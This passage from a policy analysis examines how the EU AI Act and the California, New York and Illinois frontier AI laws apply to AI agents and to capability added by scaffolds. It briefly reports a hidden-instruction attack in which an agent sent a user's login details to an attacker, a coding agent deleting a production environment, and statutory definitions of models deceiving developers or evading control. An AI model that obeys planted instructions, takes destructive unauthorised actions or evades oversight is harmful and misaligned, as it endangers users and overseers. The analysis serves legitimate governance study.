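- The start-up, as provider of the system, must avoid the prohibited practices and follow the transparency rules.
- The customer, as deployer, must also avoid prohibited uses. Both it and the start-up have to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with the agent.

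Under the Act, nobody has to assess the agent as the start-up assembled it. The start-up knows which tools it added but has no duty to examine the risks they create. The model's developer has that duty only for systemic risks and foreseeable kinds of integration, and it has never seen this agent. Gardhouse and colleagues say a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular combination of agent design, tools and surroundings.

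No one has to protect the agent against hidden instructions either. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) describe an attacker who planted commands in a web page. An agent browsing the page obeyed them and sent its user's login details to an outside server. Gardhouse and Oueslati conclude that only model providers must address misuse, and that the general cybersecurity requirements for providers of agents do not list this kind of attack. Those requirements, in Article 15, apply only to high-risk systems, so the start-up does not have to meet them.

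The start-up also need not provide a way to stop the agent or undo its actions. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage. An office agent that wiped a shared drive would cause similar but lesser harm. The Act's system rules would not require the start-up to report it, since they require incident reports only from providers of high-risk systems. The developer must inform the start-up about the model, but Article 53 does not require the start-up to tell the developer how the model behaved in practice.

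If the agent negotiated with a supplier's agent and the two caused harm together, responsibility would be even less clear. The Code recognises such risks, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance in it on how to mitigate them or whether model providers are responsible for them.

Different authorities would supervise the companies as well. The AI Office has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, and under the Omnibus it also supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the model. National authorities supervise the rest. If the developer sold the office agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. Because a start-up sells it, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent, so supervision is divided between the authorities in the same way that knowledge of the product is divided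 between the companies.

"Nobody" here means nobody under the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that also bind agent providers, including the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The GDPR will apply once the agent opens an email containing personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act may require some of the security that Article 15 does not. Liability law can compensate a customer for a wiped drive, but only after the harm, and it leaves the start-up to decide how much testing is worth paying for.

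The Omnibus also shows that legislators can put a duty on every system provider without relying on the high-risk list. It bans systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The start-up would have to meet this test if its agent could make images. Under the Omnibus, providers of systems meant to produce intimate images lawfully are expected to have a way to collect and prove consent. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that a model lacks this information, but the system around the model can collect it. No comparable rule requires the start-up to protect its agent against hidden instructions.

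### The same agent, screening job applicants

If a customer's personnel department connects the agent to its hiring records and has it rank applicants, the system becomes high-risk. The start-up's product and the model are unchanged, but recruitment is among the uses in Annex III. The system remains high-risk even if a recruiter reviews the ranking. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification, because it does not change the system's purpose.

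Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system. The deployer then takes on a provider's duties, including documentation and conformity assessment, for a product it didn't build. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) makes a similar point about repurposed systems, and adds that an agent's intended purpose can be harder to discern than that of other software. Deployers may also find it hard to discern. If a recruiter pastes fifty CVs into an agent without changing a setting or signing anything, it is unclear whether she has "modified" its purpose, and her employer may not realise that the question exists.

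The Omnibus amended Article 25 to help companies in this position. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system but must cooperate with the new provider by supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. The same paragraph exempts an original provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

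Who has which duties therefore depends on what the start-up wrote. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

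| The start-up's materials | Provider of the high-risk system | The start-up's position |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently exclude hiring and other high-risk uses | The customer, under Article 25 | It probably owes the customer no cooperation |
| Exclude them in the terms of service, but elsewhere show that hiring is a feasible and foreseeable use | The start-up, from the outset | It owes the full high-risk duties |
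| Offer a general assistant and exclude nothing | The start-up, from the outset | It owes the full high-risk duties |

In the first row, a start-up that excludes high-risk uses carefully enough to avoid the heavy duties will probably also have met the condition for refusing to cooperate. The customer then has the most duties and the least information. This is partly fair, since the customer ignored a clear warning, and the prospect may deter others. But it does little to protect the applicants, who would depend on a company that cannot see inside the system.

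Another paragraph of Article 25 gives the customer some help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This appears to cover both the start-up and the model's developer, and it has no exemption for suppliers who forbade the use. But a supplier that is allowed to refuse cooperation under one paragraph is unlikely to volunteer it under another, and the customer may never have dealt with the developer.

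The draft also leaves it unclear how to classify general agents. An agent that can read and compare documents can also read and compare CVs, so an authority could find its use in hiring foreseeable even if the contract excludes it. A strict reading would make many general agents high-risk from the start, while a lenient one would let all of them avoid that classification through careful contract wording. The Commission accepted comments until 23 June 2026 and was expected to adopt a final text after reviewing them, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, so the rule could still change. The high-risk duties for hiring systems do not begin until December 2027.

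### The "artifact-centric" criticism and the Commission's answer

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act has difficulty with agents because it regulates an artifact, a discrete model or system that a company finishes and supplies. They say the Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around the artifact at deployment, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each human participant has a clear role. They think these assumptions work for much conventional software but expect them to fail for agents, which act over long periods and adapt as they go.

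The criticism applies to rules on systems as well as models, as its opening example shows. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than a thousand dollars and gave away a PlayStation. Two sites and a vending machine are weak evidence, and the stakes were trivial. But if a whole system can perform well in one office and badly in another, testing the system instead of the model would not remove the problem.

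Gardhouse and Oueslati find the same assumptions in the detailed high-risk duties. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer, which exists when software sorts labelled images. They contrast this with an agent allocating housing assistance, which must balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention and has no single correct output. Ranking job applicants raises the same difficulty. The Act also expects a human to be able to halt a system, but stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed.

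The label fits the model rules better than the system rules. In the applicant-screening case, the use changed while the product stayed the same, and the Act did respond. Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the role of the deployer all concern what people do with a system. Even the robustness requirement in Article 15 mentions errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The criticism is stronger for drift that no one causes deliberately. The Act's concept of "substantial modification" covers changes to a system that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and it is uncertain whether six months of accumulated memory in an agent counts as one.

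The Commission, by contrast, holds that the definitions of system and model are "sufficient to cover AI agents" and that both sets of rules apply to them. A good argument for this is that only the developer can change the model, so it should deal with dangers that come from the model's capabilities and would otherwise recur in every product built on it. The system's provider chooses the purpose, so it should deal with dangers that come from the purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, since they think developers can prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than each agent builder could. On this view, the lack of duties for an ordinary office agent is deliberate. If every tool that drafts emails needed a conformity assessment, small companies would bear most of the cost. A customer whose files go missing can use contract and liability law.

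This answer is convincing for minor and isolated harms. It is weaker for a harm that is small in each case but large in total, such as a single hidden-instruction attack that works against thousands of firms using similar agents. The agents need not be high-risk. The harm may not count as systemic either, because the same attack could also work on agents running on weaker models, so the risk would not be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Similarly, if a scaffold makes a modest model dangerous, the Commission could designate the model, but the duties would then fall on the model's developer and not on whoever built the scaffold.

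The Commission calls its own considerations on agents preliminary, and the AI Office has sought outside technical help with evaluating their safety and security.

The office agent escapes the heavy duties because it has no listed purpose. Classification by purpose is older than the company frameworks, so the product safety tradition explains this gap better than borrowing from the developers' practice does.

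Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on agents that are high-risk and also run on a systemic-risk model, which is where the Act imposes the most duties. The remedies that Gardhouse and Oueslati propose are correspondingly modest and could be adopted without amending the Act. Technical standards for providers of high-risk systems would take account of agents, and the AI Office would give model providers guidance on matters such as which integrations count as foreseeable. Neither remedy would give the start-up any new duty for its office agent, because the start-up is not a model provider and its system is not high-risk.

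## What American frontier statutes attach their duties to

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety duties for companies training the largest models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe its main terms. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a later amendment limited it to those whose computing cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing their models and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness caused such a harm.

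Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as expensive ones, so a law covering only the expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The second objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, made a few months earlier, that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing its setting.

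Newsom agreed with the bill's sponsor that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law with a firmer basis in evidence. The following June, the working group he convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the new law, explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they hold most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of SB 53.

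### One template in three states

New York passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. An amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, then repealed the central article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as an alignment. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some duties wait until 2028.

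Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in all three states. Whole definitions match almost word for word, and New York's legislature repeated California's finding that developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". This shared wording shows that the states borrowed from one another, but not whether California borrowed from the developers.

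A company comes under these laws by training a frontier model, which is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A person who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. A software company with billions in sales has no duties under these laws if it has not trained such a model or started to.

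All three laws use California's definition of catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The single incident that causes the harm must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
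- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. A risk does not count if it comes from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, or from lawful activity of the federal government.

### The duties, one by one

California requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, and New York and Illinois copied the list. It includes thresholds, mitigations, release decisions, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, internal governance and the risks of internal use. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A developer can break only the promises its framework contains, so requiring detail gives a prosecutor more promises to enforce.

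Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, as well as a way for the public to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

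Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which are of four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

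Deception of the developer is the only incident reportable before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would, on a literal reading, have nothing to report until somebody was hurt.

The table lists each duty and what it attaches to, meaning the thing or event that triggers the duty once the law covers a company.

| Duty | Who owes it | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Attaches to |
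|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Developer |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more required of large ones | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Deployment |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | The same | Developer |
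| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Incident |
| Warn an authority of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Incident |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developer |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | Yes | Not in the Act | Yes | Developer |
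| File names, owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs | Large developers | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year | Developer |
| Commission an independent audit | Large developers | No | No | Every year from January 2028 | Developer |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Developer |

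Training a large model brings a company within the law, but the duties in the table attach to the company, its releases and its accidents rather than to the model as such. A large developer that trains a frontier model and never releases it still needs a framework covering it. None of the three states prescribes a test that every frontier model must undergo. Model-level testing comes in through the framework, in which a developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and which it must then follow. The term "model regulation" therefore accurately describes who these statutes cover but only loosely describes what they require.

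All three statutes impose duties on more companies than they penalize, because only large developers can be fined. A laboratory that has trained a frontier model but earns $300 million a year must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty provisions do not cover it. Its employees can still sue under California's whistleblower rules.

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and nothing about what the model can do or where it is used. The Illinois audit goes deeper, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the step that takes Illinois beyond the other two states. The auditor sees unredacted documents and decides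 whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency rules, but does not have to test any model or product.

The word "deploy" also means something different here than in Europe. In EU law, a deployer is the user of a system, such as a hospital or employer. In the American statutes, to deploy a model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition shows that legislators expected customers to build on models, but the duty arises when the developer hands the model over, and a customer who combines it with other software owes no duty. New York's Act mentions other parties only to preserve a large developer's defence that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm.

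A developer can also put a released model to a substantially different use without having to publish a new transparency report. Suppose it publishes a report for a model in January, and in June puts the same weights into an agent that can run commands on customers' computers. A new report is due only for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and the developer's own framework explains when a modification is substantial. If the framework counts only changes to the weights, the developer would probably owe no new report for the agent.

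### Where agents appear in the texts

The laws cover agents more fully than the compute threshold suggests. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model and depends on what the model does in the world. The definition addresses autonomy in the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and loss of control in the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which applies to an agent working for a customer as well as one in the laboratory. A developer's framework must also address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use.

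None of the duties mentions the tools a model can call, the scaffold around it, its memory, the permissions a customer grants, or groups of agents. The closest language is "other software", which appears in the definition of deployment and in the exclusion for harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A developer may still consider these things, and would have to if it took its framework seriously, since a model without tools can hardly carry out a cyberattack. The statutes leave the choice of test conditions to the developer, whereas the European Code of Practice calls for evaluations to include tools and scaffolds.

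A regulator might also argue that an agent, with its tools, is a "model" under the California and New York statutes. Both define an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" with some level of autonomy, whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". The EU defines an AI system in very similar words. The argument is weak because a frontier model must be trained, and an agent's permissions are not trained. Illinois takes its general definition of AI from an unrelated statute on digital likenesses.

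Read literally, the wording on autonomy, which was meant to capture autonomous agents, also excludes harm caused by closely directed ones. Suppose a criminal gives an agent built on a frontier model a single instruction to attack an electricity network, then leaves it alone for two days, and it causes two billion dollars of damage. This is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so it falls within the definition. If the criminal instead approves every step and the damage is the same, a human has supervised the conduct throughout, so on a literal reading the harm falls outside the definition.

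Accidents are a larger omission. Suppose an electricity company gives an agent authority over its equipment, and the agent misreads a sensor and shuts down the network at the same cost. The agent had permission to act, so this is probably not a cyberattack. It is not obviously theft or any of the other listed crimes, and an agent that makes a mistake while following instructions has not evaded anyone's control. The damage would exceed the threshold twice over, but none of the listed conduct would fit. Yet this accident depends most on the agent's permissions and the company's equipment, which the developer cannot see.

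The hidden-instruction attack on thousands of office agents is harder to classify. An agent that sends its user's passwords to a stranger may be committing something like theft, perhaps with no human watching. But the law counts damage from "a single incident", and it is unclear from the texts whether one attack repeated against thousands of firms is one incident or thousands.

The reporting duty is narrower still. It covers deception "against the frontier developer", so if an agent hides its actions from a customer's monitoring, the developer need not report it unless harm follows, even though the agent may be evading its user's control. The customer need not tell the developer, which can report only what it discovers. Members of the public may file reports, which could help when a customer notices the deception.

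### Regulating the company instead

In a paper published in July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier law should apply to companies based on the companies' own characteristics, regardless of the properties of any one model or use. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The law often relies on proxies, but critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute was already failing as one. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power when responding to a user, along with a much smaller model, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Training compute is also becoming harder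 to define. A regulator has to decide whether to count the computing used to produce synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and was restarted. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently, and a company could count its compute in a way that keeps it just below the threshold.

A threshold based on dangerous properties would avoid relying on a proxy but create a worse incentive. If finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, it would have reason not to look for one. Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar concern about leaving the tests to developers.

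Some risks at a frontier company do not come from a single model. The company might hire a saboteur or fail to protect a secret algorithm. It might use a model to trade in financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the staff and other software working with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model that has some. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the combination might be. They also ask why hundreds of small models working in parallel should pose less danger than one large model merely because each took less computing to train.

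They argue that regulating uses fails for different reasons. If a model learns to deceive during training, its users cannot detect this and may be its victims. Legislators also cannot list in advance the dangerous uses of a technology that can do almost anything. And the rules soon cover harmless conduct too. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs and services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

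Companies change more slowly than models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that regulators can approve drugs one product at a time, since a manufacturer's later conduct does not usually make a shipped drug more dangerous. Regulators supervise banks as institutions because a bank's failings can make a sound financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking, because safeguards need constant maintenance against new attacks. Their sample rule would cover anyone spending more than a billion dollars a year on research and development of general-purpose AI models.

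SB 53 goes partway toward this proposal. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which a model brings a company under the law and the duties then cover the company's wider activities. The bill's rules on governance, internal use and the security of weights fit that description. California's revenue test differs from theirs, though. A laboratory that spent billions on research but sold little would meet their test without becoming a "large" developer in California. SB 53 also leaves the problem of many small models unsolved, because a developer's framework need cover only its frontier models. The whistleblower chapter is broader. It defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size, so an employee could report a danger from the small ones.

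Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the main claim of the critics of model regulation, that safety usually belongs to "the systems and processes in which a model is embedded". They still recommend supervising frontier companies because they expect those companies to build and control the most widely used systems for the foreseeable future. If they are right, supervising a handful of companies covers most of the agents that matter, but if other firms build the agents, regulating frontier companies leaves the same gap as regulating models.

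Suppose a firm of ten people uses another company's model to build an agent that finds and exploits weaknesses in software. The firm has never trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so none of the three states treats it as a frontier developer. It does not have to write a framework, publish a report, or tell anyone if the agent escapes its control. If the underlying model is a frontier model, its developer has duties, including reporting any critical safety incident it discovers. If the underlying model falls below the threshold, nobody has any duty under these statutes. The spending test would also exclude the firm, partly by design, since Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare start-ups. It might exclude a much larger firm as well, because their sample definition counts spending on developing models, and a company could spend heavily on agents without developing a model.

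### Whether SB 53 answered the veto

Newsom objected to how much SB 1047 demanded and to what it covered, and SB 53 responded mainly to the first objection. It replaces the duty of reasonable care with disclosure requirements, so it does not impose strict standards on a large system's basic functions. The incident reports and published assessments it requires also provide the kind of evidence Newsom had asked for.

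The Act changed little about coverage. The threshold is still 10²⁶ FLOP. The Act excludes the "smaller, specialized models" that worried Newsom, both because they are small and because a foundation model must be trained on broad data and designed for general use. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the legislature acknowledged in one of its findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. No duty depends on whether a model is used in a hospital or a video game. The setting of use appears only where a developer states the model's intended uses and restrictions.

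California could reply that it regulates uses of AI through other laws. In his veto message, Newsom counted more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the preceding month. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey also argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But disclosures about developers contain little information about deployment, and California has few means of checking them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own judgement that the law "does a little, not enough".

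Later revision may not close the gap in California. The Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it must keep them aimed at models "at the frontier" and at "well-resourced" developers. It has no mandate to propose duties for a small firm with a powerful agent. New York's supervisory office has more discretion. It can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, and from 2028 its annual report must include any changes to the law that it recommends.

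## Capability added by tools, scaffolds and running time

Training fixes a model's weights, but the people who use the model afterwards can still make it more capable. The ten-person firm that builds a hacking agent on another company's model adds capability in this way without coming under any of the three American statutes. Goemans and colleagues sort today's gains from outside the model by source: extra computing while the model runs, a better system around it, or access to assets that few people hold. Gains from different sources often combine. For example, tools may enable a cyber agent to recognise weaknesses, and extra computing may help it succeed more often by letting it search many programs and try many attacks.

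### Where the added capability comes from

Inference is the running of a trained model, and inference gain is the improvement that comes from using more computing power for it, either in one long attempt with room to plan and correct mistakes or in many attempts at the same problem. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a practice server on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in twenty tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise a success, which is easy with a server and much harder with a plan that nobody has carried out.

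Early language models improved little when run for longer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training, made later models better at using extra time, and OpenAI's o1 made the change obvious in late 2024. A smaller model can now offset some of its disadvantage by running longer. Goemans and colleagues report that a technique called recursive self-aggregation raised a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to the level of o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

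A developer that tests a model with a fixed computing budget learns what the model can do on that budget, but a user may use more. Inference gain also makes the safeguards on closed models less valuable, because a malicious user who is refused can switch to a somewhat weaker open-weight model and run it for longer.

Systems gain is the capability a builder adds to a model with tools, memory, elaborate instructions or several copies working together. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Several outside groups have since built systems that help find such flaws. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for cyber-espionage.

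Most products built on frontier models do not add capabilities that matter for safety, because standard tools and prompting methods are widely available and testers already use them. The concern is the minority that do, because testers who give a model tools measure it with one particular scaffold, and somebody may build a better one a month after release. Scaffolds also spread more easily than closed models, since anyone with access to a suitable model can copy a published design.

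Asset gain comes from assets that the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data on pathogens, undisclosed software flaws or a government's expertise in nuclear physics. A model that gives an ordinary user little help with a weapon might give much more to a state laboratory that adds its own secret protocols. Testers cannot check this without the protocols. A security agency could run the test for them, but its assets may not resemble another government's, so the result would be hard to generalise. However, only the few who already hold such assets can obtain the gain.

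### Measuring a gain in units of training

A five-point improvement on a mathematics benchmark and a five-point improvement on a coding benchmark may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. To calculate it, one estimates the training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced model, then divides by the compute used to train the original model.

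The simplest cases compare a small enhanced model with a large plain one. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

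Other cases need an assumption about how performance grows with compute. In one, researchers used a second model, a verifier, to choose the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. Training the verifier on human judgements of each step raised the score by about 8 points. A model trained with roughly 200 times more compute had scored 20 points higher than a smaller one. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

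| Enhancement | Gain in training compute, on the tasks measured | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning a model to answer questions with a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 | About 0.01% | 1 |
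| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 |
| An agent that searches, remembers and learns from its mistakes (LATS) | More than 10 | None | About 80 |
| A verifier that rates 100 candidate solutions | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. The fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many more people could afford one than could afford to train a frontier model.

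A compute-equivalent gain is specific to one task, whereas extra training tends to improve a model at nearly everything. A calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic but not its chemistry. Davidson and colleagues also took their figures from other people's papers, which may have featured the benchmarks where a technique looked best. The same technique can help a large model more than a small one. A high figure may mean that more training does little for the task, so that any small improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group.

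These cautions apply to a claim about asset gain by Goemans and colleagues, who cite this survey as evidence that specialised data can match a thousandfold increase in training. One estimate near that size, 1,700, is for a Google model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers and tested on hard mathematics. Davidson and colleagues say that some estimates calculated this way seem implausibly high. Their direct comparison of two models gave a lower bound of 67, which is still large. But the data were scientific papers, and the effect of classified material on a current model remains unknown.

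The 2023 figures are also dated. Developers now train models to reason step by step, which was then a prompting technique. Because an enhancement added to one model can be built into the next, a gain measured against one generation's plain model is a poor guide to what a scaffold adds to its successor.

### What the gains do to compute thresholds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds an enhancement with a fivefold gain on some task. On that task the model performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The model still falls outside those states' statutes because its training compute remains 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The statutes also count the developer's fine-tuning, but at 1 percent of the original training that would bring the total to only 3.03 × 10²⁵. European law would already presume that this model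 carries systemic risk, since its threshold is 10²⁵. But a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and given the same enhancement would fall below the European threshold, even though it would perform on that task like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵.

How much it matters that an enhanced model falls outside the law depends on the task. It does no harm if the enhancement is a calculator, but a scaffold for finding software flaws may make the model as dangerous in that one respect as models whose developers must publish a safety framework.

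Reasoning models extended this problem from add-ons to mainstream model development. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains how legislators had benefited from relying on pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Pretraining needed so many chips and so much energy that regulators could see who was doing it, and its results were roughly predictable from the amount of compute and data. If developers can improve their models by having them reason for longer, the extra computing is spread over millions of answers, and nobody adds it to a training total.

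The wording of the laws makes this hard to fix by interpretation. Article 51 of the EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute used for a model's training, a phrase that Caputo thinks would have to be "stretched quite far" to capture what makes reasoning models capable. The reinforcement learning that produces such a model is training and can reasonably be counted, but the compute it uses to answer a user's question is not. Caputo adds that "model" was a reasonable choice of word when legislators drafted the Act but has become a liability as systems and agents turn into important sources of risk.

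The Commission can designate a model below the European threshold, but Caputo expected the threshold to matter more than that power suggests, because an office with few staff needs a simple way to decide which models to look at. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the systemic-risk part of the Code of Practice, worried instead that the threshold would cover too many models. They had written the chapter for perhaps 5 to 15 companies, and their statement accompanying the final text cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on measures other than compute, including capability.

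Caputo wrote in January 2025, when reports suggested that leading laboratories were disappointed with their latest large training runs, though he acknowledged that others disputed this. Developers have kept training large models since then, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. So far, developers have used longer running time alongside large-scale training rather than in place of it. Compute thresholds still identify companies with the money to build the strongest base models, but they have become less useful for ranking the resulting systems by capability.

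### One model, two harnesses

A recent comparison shows how much the software around a model can matter even when the model's weights do not change. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 its makers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the games in two harnesses (another word for scaffolds), and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results.

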